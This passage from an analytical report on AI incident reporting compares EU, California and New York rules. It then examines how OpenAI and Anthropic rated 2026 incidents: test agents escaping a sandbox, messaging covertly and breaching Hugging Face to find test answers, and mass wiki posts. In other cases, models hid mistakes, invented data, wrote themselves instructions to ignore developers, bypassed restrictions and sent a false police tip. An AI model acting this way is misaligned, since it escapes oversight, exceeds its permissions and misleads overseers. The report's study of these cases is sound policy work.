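For now, the more important duty falls on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

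A voluntary code of practice gives these companies a way to comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines by type of harm:

| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to |
| --- | --- |
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights |
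| 10 days | A death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then file a final report within 60 days. It must also include any related pattern of near misses, but a near miss alone doesn't require a report.

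The five-day category goes beyond the Act, which doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. If someone steals the weights but hasn't used them yet, the code seems to require a report. But the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, and under the Act an incident is serious only if it has one of the four listed results.

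Lawyers and consultants already disagree about when companies have to report incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI to submit its report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, thinks the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

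### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" using both numerical thresholds and a list of specific kinds of conduct (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so 51 serious injuries without a death would meet the threshold.

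The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Companies report "critical safety incidents", rather than catastrophic risks as such, to the state's incident system. The category has four parts. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which must meet the large thresholds above. Two others require only one death or bodily injury, caused in one case by unauthorised access to a model's weights and in the other by loss of control of the model. The last requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring,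 outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A developer must report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer first judges whether an event qualifies, and the state's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) match California's almost word for word, but the deadlines are stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after deciding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. This means a company cannot gain time by postponing its conclusion. California's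 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for delay.

### Which laws cover the hospital accident

In the earlier hospital example, an AI agent gave 40,000 patients the wrong allergy and medication lists, and four of them died. The table compares the laws and gives the likely result under each.

| Law | Harm unit and number | Must harm have occurred? | Who decides first, and the deadline | Hospital accident |
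| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One death, or "serious" harm without a number | Yes, with a partial exception for rights | The system's provider; 2 to 15 days | A serious incident, but possibly not reportable |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | As above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Mostly; unclear for stolen weights | The model's provider; 2 to 15 days | Reportable if the agent uses such a model |
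| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion; one injury for stolen weights or loss of control | Yes, except for deception | The model's developer; 15 days or 24 hours | Probably not reportable |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | The model's developer; 72 hours or 24 hours | Probably not reportable |

Under the EU definition, the deaths make this a serious incident even though the agent's errors reached the patients through doctors and pharmacists. The Commission's draft gives a similar example, in which a wrong AI analysis leads a physician to choose a harmful treatment. But the draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by the system's users. The agent's provider could argue that pharmacists should have caught the wrong lists, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a fault.

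The corrupted records might also count as an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The draft counts the loss of patient data only if nobody can reliably restore it, and the hospital group did restore its records. But on the Monday after the accident, nobody would have known whether that was possible. In that situation, the draft calls for an initial report from the provider within two days, so uncertainty leads to an earlier report.

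The provider may still have no duty to report. An agent that merges records might not be high-risk, and if it counts as a medical device, the Act requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Medical devices have separate incident rules. If the agent runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models, the model's maker would have to report the deaths within 10 days of learning that its model was involved.

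Four deaths are far below the main threshold in California and New York, but the same mistake could kill 4,000 people without becoming a catastrophic risk under either law. The agent didn't help to build a weapon, evade anyone's control or do anything that would be murder if a person did it, since a clerk who mixed up the records would have been careless. A lawyer might try the "loss of control" category, which requires only one injury and which neither law defines, but this agent was doing its assigned job badly.

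The freight agent's $600 million in losses would probably fall outside the definitions too, because the sum is under $1 billion and the EU draft's account of harm to property mainly concerns damage to objects. An AI law aimed at catastrophes can reasonably leave ordinary hospital and freight accidents to other regulators, but both industries may use the same model, and neither regulator would then see the whole pattern of its failures.

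### Ten incidents under one framework

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, investigated whether rules like these would detect the incidents they are meant to catch. They designed their own framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance. It has eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

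1. **Cause:** Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. **Scope:** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military use?
3. **Immediate escalation:** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did its developer lose control?
4. **Pattern:** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors rate them together.
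5. **Harm:** What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. **Spread:** Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. **Permanence:** Does irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share?

An incident that meets the third criterion is escalated even if no harm has been confirmed. Otherwise, incidents are escalated mainly when they cause harm at Level 4 or above that spreads across borders. Less severe incidents that still point to a wider danger lead to an alert, and assessors discard the rest.

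The team then put ten incidents through the framework:

| Incident | Result |
| --- | --- |
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents | Alert |
| ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
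| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-made news | Escalate |
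| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The five escalations, two alerts and three discards look sensible on the whole. The espionage case was the easiest, because the chain of events was identifiable and AI's role was clear. The Moltbook researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work much like passwords. The harm was modest, but someone else could have used the data to do much more, so the case was classed as an alert under the near-miss criterion.

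The cases were discarded for different reasons. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot, and the military case fell under a scope exclusion. OpenAI's systems might have helped prevent the school shooting, but Gomez and colleagues did not consider AI one of its causes.

### Two severe cases that stayed at Level 3

Regulators treated the harm in both the Grok images case and the ChatGPT case as severe, but neither case reached Level 4 in any one category of the severity scale. The main harms were psychological distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity, which the scale's descriptions don't capture well. Both cases scored Level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for combining categories, so five Level 3 scores get the same rating as one, as they do under the highest-level rule in the hospital example.

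This makes the two escalations hard to explain. Gomez and colleagues write that both cases passed the Level 4 test once assessors grouped the individual events, and that millions of Grok images together reached Level 4 or 5. But they also write that neither case reached Level 4 in a single category when assessed against the scale's quantified descriptions. Under a strict reading of their rules, both should probably have ended as alerts, which would make the totals three escalations, four alerts and three discards. The assessors' judgement that these harms were severe seems right to me, but it doesn't follow from the scale as written.

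A rule that turned three Level 3 ratings into a Level 4 would fix these two cases, but it would risk double counting. One person's distress over a fake image might be counted under health, privacy and dignity, even though it is largely the same harm. Better descriptions of psychological harm would address the problem more directly. Gomez and colleagues also suggest raising the severity when victims are especially vulnerable, such as children or people who already have psychosis. Some developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental illness, but this information doesn't affect how anyone rates an incident.

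### Waiting for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why existing rules miss incidents. The first is that the rules require harm to have already occurred. A company may see that its model helped someone with a biological weapon, or that a thief copied its weights, but it can't see whether harm follows. By the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late to prevent it.

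California's reporting law is slightly narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest. It covers stolen model weights only after death or bodily injury, a condition that *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* attributes to late amendments. Gomez and colleagues also include property damage, but that wording comes from the state's separate whistleblower protections, reproduced in Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107*.

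Their remedy is a short list of events that companies must report immediately. World Health Organization rules similarly require countries to report even one case of smallpox. The comparison only partly holds, because a laboratory can confirm smallpox, but experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer gave real help with a weapon. The theft of model weights is better suited to the list, since a company can often confirm it without predicting its consequences.

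New York's legislature had already passed a similar rule. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier version that would have required companies to report stolen or escaped weights, failed controls and models acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The legislature later replaced it with the present text, under which only deception is reportable before anyone is hurt.

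The proposed framework also has a weakness. Assessors must decide whether AI was a cause before they reach the list of immediate triggers, so the ricin case stopped at the first question. That may have been right, because the accused already knew some toxicology. But in an urgent case, waiting to confirm the cause can waste as much time as waiting to confirm the harm. The EU code avoids much of this delay by accepting a reasonable suspicion.

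### Counting incidents one at a time

Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues estimate that each image might rate only Level 2 or 3, so a reviewer who assessed them separately could handle millions without escalating any. A legal threshold for a "single incident" creates the same problem. If an unsupervised agent steals $20 million from each of 60 companies, the total is $1.2 billion. California's law doesn't define an incident, and it would cover the thefts if they count as one incident but not if they count as 60.

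MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", although it required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The enacted law halved the casualty threshold but dropped schemes and courses of conduct.

The EU code lets companies put similar incidents in one report, but each incident must already be serious on its own, so this mostly saves paperwork. DORA, an EU law for financial firms, requires firms to add up incidents with the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues want AI incidents to be added up too, with different time windows for those linked by technical causes, shared capabilities and similar contexts.

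This is probably their most useful proposal, though its effect depends on how broadly regulators define a shared cause. Sixty thefts that exploit the same software fault clearly belong together. But if regulators also count "people misuse image generators" as a root cause, almost any popular product will eventually reach the top of the scale. Grouping incidents also requires information that no company has alone. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that even perfect data sharing between AI developers would have missed the pattern.

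### Definitions that nobody can test

To decide whether an incident breached "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a company has to identify the relevant laws, work out what would breach each one and find evidence in its own data. Few could do this in 15 days. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend that regulators choose measurable substitutes beforehand, such as a particular gap between groups in a recruitment system's rejection rates.

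California's main threshold has the opposite problem. It is easy to test but misses moderate harm, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people. DORA offers an intermediate approach, with several lower thresholds:

- more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected
- more than 24 hours of disruption
- two or more EU countries affected
- a financial impact above €100,000

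The hospital accident would exceed DORA's limits for duration and cost, although it affected 40,000 patients, below the limit of 100,000, and only 2% of the records the agent processed. But regulators couldn't apply DORA's numbers to AI unchanged. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so a fault that reached 100,000 of them would affect well under 0.1%. If a regulator required a report of every such fault, it might receive too many to read.

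### Harm that never stops

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call this kind of harm, which has no clear beginning or end, a "standing condition". If it counts as an incident, the company is permanently in breach of the threshold, which makes the threshold useless as an alarm, but if it doesn't count, the company never has to report it.

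The figure also doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT made worse. Some would have been ill anyway, and in most individual cases nobody can tell whether ChatGPT made them worse. Researchers could learn more by comparing large groups of users, or by tracking the rate as the product changes.

Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and reporting unusual changes, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first agree on what to count. OpenAI's risk factors overlap with what Anthropic calls "disempowerment potential", for example, but the two measures aren't comparable. Companies would then measure continuously, instead of publishing occasional studies, and set a tolerance, meaning a level or rate of increase that requires a report.

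With a baseline of 0.07% and a tolerance of 20%, a company would report when the rate passed 0.084%, or about 600,000 people if the number of users stayed the same. As with capability thresholds, the baseline would have to stay fixed so that a slow rise would still be reported.

A tolerance also shows whether harm is getting worse, but not whether the starting level was acceptable. If 500,000 people a week is already too many, a company could stay within its tolerance for years while the harm continued. A regulator would need a separate limit on the level of harm, and evidence about how much of that harm the product causes. Companies hold most of that evidence and have little incentive to report it, which is the strongest argument Gomez and colleagues give for mandatory reporting.

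### How much ten incidents can prove

Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents, wrote the criteria and scored the results themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Assessors could disagree about the coding agent, for example. Gomez and colleagues classified it as loss of control but gave it only an alert, although their third criterion requires immediate escalation when a developer loses control. Whether the case meets that criterion depends on how much control an agent has to escape before it counts as a loss.

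The two Russian cases in the sample also share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so they aren't fully independent. Because the team picked incidents to cover different kinds of danger, the 50% escalation rate doesn't measure how often AI incidents in general deserve an international response.

The study criticizes the EU and Californian definitions mainly by comparing their wording with the new framework. It didn't apply the definitions to each incident to count how many each would miss. Comparing the wording is enough to show that gaps exist, since a threshold for a "single incident" has no rule for adding incidents up, but not how many serious cases the definitions miss or how many false alarms the proposed remedies would cause. To measure both, independent teams would have to score a much larger set of incidents, including many that turned out to be harmless, without seeing one another's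 answers.

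## How companies rate an incident after it has happened

Independent teams can take months to score an incident, but the company whose model caused it has to judge the severity within hours, usually with incomplete information, and then decide how to describe it to everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this several times in the second half of 2026. They described severity in words, and neither appears to have had a published scale that fitted the events.

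### What OpenAI has published about its response plan

OpenAI rates incidents internally under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how to decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, determine its severity and notify the right teams. OpenAI summarised the plan in its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. An alert can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Response teams then investigate the root cause, scope and impact, and the company checks whether any law or voluntary commitment requires it to tell outsiders.

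The summary contains no severity levels and no unit for distinguishing them. It also leaves out who assigns the rating, whether anyone can change it later and whether the public will learn it. OpenAI describes the plan's definitions as "optimized for operational decision-making", which is sensible, since an engineer responding to an alert mainly needs to know whom to contact. But nobody outside the company can check whether it rated an embarrassing incident by the same rule as a harmless one.

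The only amounts of harm the framework specifies, 50 deaths or $1 billion, are far above anything reported in the 2026 cases. The framework also mentions a separate plan for some cybersecurity incidents. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, somebody therefore has to decide first which kind of incident it is.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

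Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. Its notice warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, as ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident* reports. OpenAI (2026) announced its own part on 21 July. On 26 August it published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Between them, the two companies had by then judged the severity of these events at least six times:

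| Date | Who judged | Judgement | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | No need to stop the test | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | A security incident | An outage and a takeover of an internal service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | A breach | Exposed datasets and credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI | An "unprecedented cyber incident" | Novelty and the models' skill |
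| 28 July | OpenAI | A "platform-level compromise", worse than anything else found so far | Depth of access |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A "warning shot" | What capable agents can now do |

The June judgement is the most open to dispute. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test. The agents were leaving one another messages on an internal service and using it to move around the network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue, and two weeks later the models broke into Hugging Face.

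The staff were watching a test in which models are supposed to attack things, and the activity behind the alert was inside OpenAI's own network, so the error was less obvious than the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. If severity means damage to outsiders, the alert rated close to zero and the advice was reasonable, but if it means crossing a boundary, such as agents communicating when the test was supposed to keep them apart, the alert was already serious. OpenAI apparently hadn't settled which definition to use for misaligned behaviour, since in late August it was still developing severity-based triggers for such behaviour.

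Some of the people judging the incident also lacked facts that their colleagues had. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the agents' forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders fixed the weaknesses they found, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board or what it implied. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

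The label "security incident" may have contributed, because a team that treats an event as a security problem will probably look for the broken software before asking why the agents were cooperating. A severity scale wouldn't have corrected this unless the people using it had also known about May.

OpenAI's public descriptions of the breach are hard to compare, so readers can't tell whether it considered the breach more serious in August than in July. "Unprecedented" describes novelty, and the first event of its kind can be a small one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made a similar claim when he called the incident "possibly the first of its kind". Calling it a "warning shot" is partly a prediction about later events. By contrast, when Japan's regulator raised its rating of the Fukushima accident from Level 5 to Level 7, readers could tell that the new rating was worse.

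OpenAI's update of 28 July comes closest to a scale. OpenAI put the Hugging Face breach at the top, as a compromise of a whole platform. The next level covered cases in which models had used exposed credentials to get into single accounts, including four accounts on four other services during the same incident. The lowest level covered public web tools that the models had used without breaking into anything.

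This is a natural way for security staff to sort events, but OpenAI published it after learning where the main events would rank. It also ranks events by depth of access, regardless of what the intruder did with that access. A model that emptied one customer's bank account would rank below one that got into the bank's whole system and took nothing.

The two companies also counted different things. Hugging Face reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face dataset-processing workers on which its models had run code and four private code repositories that the models had downloaded. It also stressed that the breach did not affect OpenAI's own customer data or products, which is a measure of harm to parties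 other than the victims.

OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its key findings, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, separately reviewed the models' behaviour. These reviews make the facts more trustworthy, but OpenAI still chose the words used to describe the incident's severity.

OpenAI has since changed its response process so that less depends on a quick estimate of harm. The most severe alerts from its monitors now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have been expected to pause the June test, because the activity was real, but only if somebody had rated the alert severe enough to page them.

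OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But during the investigation, OpenAI improved a monitor specifically to catch the types of behaviour it had found, so the system may do worse on behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

### The wiki incident

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Four of the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not disclosed the episode.

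This incident rates near zero on most measures of damage because hardly anyone was using the wiki. It looks enormous when measured by unauthorised actions, since there were about 850 times as many posts as the site had received edits in ten years. That count is about the same as the number of events that Hugging Face reconstructed, so a scale based on the number of actions would give the same rating to a break-in that exposed a company's credentials and to a large number of messages on an abandoned website.

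OpenAI gave the wiki incident no severity level, arguing that the field lacked standards for misalignment that causes neither a security incident nor measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* largely agrees, because the incident doesn't fit cleanly into any category in the EU's code of practice. If it did, OpenAI would report it to regulators, but the public might still never hear of it.

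Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* reports that OpenAI wrote on 5 September that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. The company promised a framework in the coming weeks. Outsiders had published the story the day before, which weakens the statement. But when an incident does almost no measurable damage, a company could honestly think there is nothing to report.

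### The standards that followed

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, eleven days after promising it, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the process in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve other organisations, take longer.

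OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, although security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. Employees who think reviewers have wrongly kept a case private can take it to senior leadership.

These tracks sort cases by how much work they need, not by how severe they are, so a trivial case and a grave one could be ready at the same time. The worst cases may come out last, because an incident that harms another organisation will usually take the longest to investigate. The EU code instead sets its deadlines by type of harm. OpenAI can move faster than its tracks require, as it did in July, when it went public a day after connecting its models with the Hugging Face breach.

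The six reports give a better idea of what OpenAI now considers worth disclosing. In them, models concealed mistakes, invented missing data, looked for leaked credentials, uploaded files to public sites without asking the user, and passed messages between training environments that should have been separate. In one case, OpenAI found 27 summaries in which a model had written itself instructions, including some to ignore messages from its developers.

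These are all types of behaviour, and none depends on the amount of damage. OpenAI also says the framework favours transparency when the significance of an incident is uncertain. The wiki posts would very probably have qualified, but OpenAI's staff would still have made the decision, and two reasonable reviewers could disagree.

A deadline also helps only after somebody has noticed the behaviour. OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour it observed in the last six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. If both are right, at least one case went unnoticed for more than four months.

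### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less dramatic behaviour. Claude had worked around restrictions on data, run commands on a server that had a basic flaw, avoided limits on one of its own tools, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

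According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site in July, and the tip was marked as spam. The form was apparently for tips about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic was rating the damage and the police were rating the delay. The police were probably also complaining about a breach of trust, which is a harm even if the tip wasted only a few seconds. Officers need to be able to take messages to a tip line seriously, and for two months they did not know that a company's software had sent them a false one.

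Anthropic also rated the cases as significantly less severe, "from an alignment and security perspective", than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. The September assessment covered tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. In those tests, one model uploaded a malicious software package and another attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

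A false tip does look minor next to these incidents, but each serious incident a company has makes the next one easier to call minor by comparison. Anthropic also responded more strongly than one would expect to an incident it rated "minimal", suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It may have been responding to what the behaviour could lead to, while its rating covered only what had happened so far.

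Suppose Anthropic had published two units of harm before July: hours of other people's work lost, and days until the affected organisation learned what had happened, with a limit of three days. The tip would have scored close to zero for lost work, which supports a rating of "minimal", but about 60 days for delay, twenty times the limit. Anthropic would have had to publish both results, including the unfavourable one that the police ended up supplying.

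The measure of delay would also need a starting point. If a company discovers a false tip eight weeks after its model sent it, and calls the police two days later, the delay is two days counted from discovery but 58 days counted from the act. California's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can take months to notice an incident and still report it on time. The Philadelphia police included detection time, which makes their measure more useful to anyone affected by the incident.

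Defining these units wouldn't settle how to weigh delay against damage, or whether a false lead in a murder case is worse than another false message that wastes as much time. It also wouldn't settle how to treat luck. If a detective had believed the tip, an innocent person might have become a suspect.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incidents" for events that caused or could have caused harm, so the tip could count as one even though it had no effect. Somebody would still have to rate it by estimating how likely the worse outcome had been. Hindsight bias would tend to lower the estimate, because everyone now knows that the tip ended up as spam.

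### Why the companies judge case by case

OpenAI's main reason, given in its technical report, is that agents can behave in new ways that don't always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. The wiki case supports this, since few people listing dangerous behaviours in 2025 would have included thousands of posts on an abandoned website.

Another reason is that the companies have no common standard. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards, and that OpenAI was acting voluntarily. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until such criteria exist, a company that was the only one to publish strict ratings could look more dangerous than competitors that published nothing.

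Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gave less detail about each case for the same reason. This is fair to the organisations, but it means readers cannot check whether "minimal" is accurate.

Legal risk probably also affects how the two companies describe incidents, though neither mentions it. A word like "unprecedented" is much easier to defend in court than a rating like "Level 4 of 5". The Next Web reports that California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach and that 15 states have demanded that companies preserve evidence about it.

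New behaviour is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of behaviours, but a much weaker reason not to fix units of harm. A company could count the outside organisations whose systems its model used without permission, and the days until each was told. It could do this for Hugging Face, the wiki and the police site without having predicted any of the behaviour. The need for secrecy is a reason to delay publishing technical details, but a provisional severity rating reveals very little to an attacker. Japan's regulator published its first rating of the Fukushima accident on the day of the earthquake.

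People also disagree about what kind of failure they are rating, which is a harder problem. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. Chen blames both weak controls and models that improved faster than OpenAI expected. Someone who regards the wiki posts as a security failure will look for damage or theft and find very little, but the same posts may alarm someone who regards them as an alignment failure and asks what the agents were trying to do and whether anyone could have stopped them. Anthropic's phrase "from an alignment and security perspective" combines these questions in a single rating. With separate ratings, a company could report that an incident did almost no damage but was still a serious failure of control.

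## How often the definitions change, and in which direction

Ratings from different years are comparable only if the definitions behind them stayed the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have changed their definitions often. Between September 2023 and July 2026, they published sixteen texts that set out their thresholds, about one every two months. The dates below come from Anthropic's changelog, the version list on Google DeepMind's website, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and its successors.

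| Version | Date | Days since the last | Main changes to definitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | — | First safety levels |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Added an AI-research threshold; downgraded the one for self-replication |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Added a weapons threshold; split the AI-research one; dropped a promise about the next level |
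| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Excluded more insiders from a security standard |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Reworded the AI-research threshold |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | None |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised the threshold for new weapons |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Revised the AI-research threshold again |
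| OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | — | Four dangers, four levels |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 | Three dangers, two levels |
| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | about 400 | Companion document with a second definition of serious harm |
| Google 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | — | First critical levels |
| Google 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 | Added deceptive models |
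| Google 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 | Added manipulation |
| Google 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 | Added lower levels; merged two dangers |

OpenAI also announced on 18 August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, 490 days after the second edition.

Anthropic published a new version every 128 days on average, and Google every 233 days. OpenAI published the two editions of its Preparedness Framework 484 days apart. If the governance framework counts as a third edition, the average gap is about 15 months.

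These averages depend heavily on what counts as a version. Anthropic averaged 222 days between versions up to 3.0 and 34 days afterwards. Between its whole-number versions, the average gap was 445 days, close to OpenAI's. The number of versions is also a poor measure of how much changed. Anthropic's version 3.2 changed no threshold and dealt mainly with who could order outside reviews, while OpenAI's single revision reworded nearly every threshold.

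Google can also move some of its thresholds without publishing a new version, so a list of versions would not show the change. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level as an early warning. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges it still far from the critical level, the response may include updating the alert threshold. This makes sense if the original warning came too early, but it also lets Google move the threshold after a model has crossed it.

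The companies also differ in when they tell the public about changes. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days afterwards to publish material updates to its governance framework.

### Sorting the changes

One way to sort the changes is to compare what the company would have to do about a particular model under the old and new wording. A change is tighter if the company has to do more or act sooner, and looser if it can do less or act later. It is clearer if it only settles cases that were in doubt. A danger has been removed if it leaves the list, and moved if it goes to a part of the framework with different duties. The company's description of the change doesn't affect the sorting.

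Here is one example of each:

- **Tighter:** In 2023, a model reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it could exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed this to "in many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to reach.
- **Looser:** Anthropic's version 2.2 "excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that one of its security standards must stop.
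- **Clearer:** OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk included the "severe harm or death of many individuals". The 2025 definition of severe harm specifies "thousands of people".
- **Moved or removed:** In 2025, OpenAI divided what it had "formerly termed Model Autonomy" into three parts and kept only one of them as a tracked danger.

In the clearer example, the direction of the change depends on how the reader interpreted the old wording. Someone who had taken "many individuals" to mean 200 would call the new definition looser.

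| Company | Tighter | Looser | Clearer | Moved or removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
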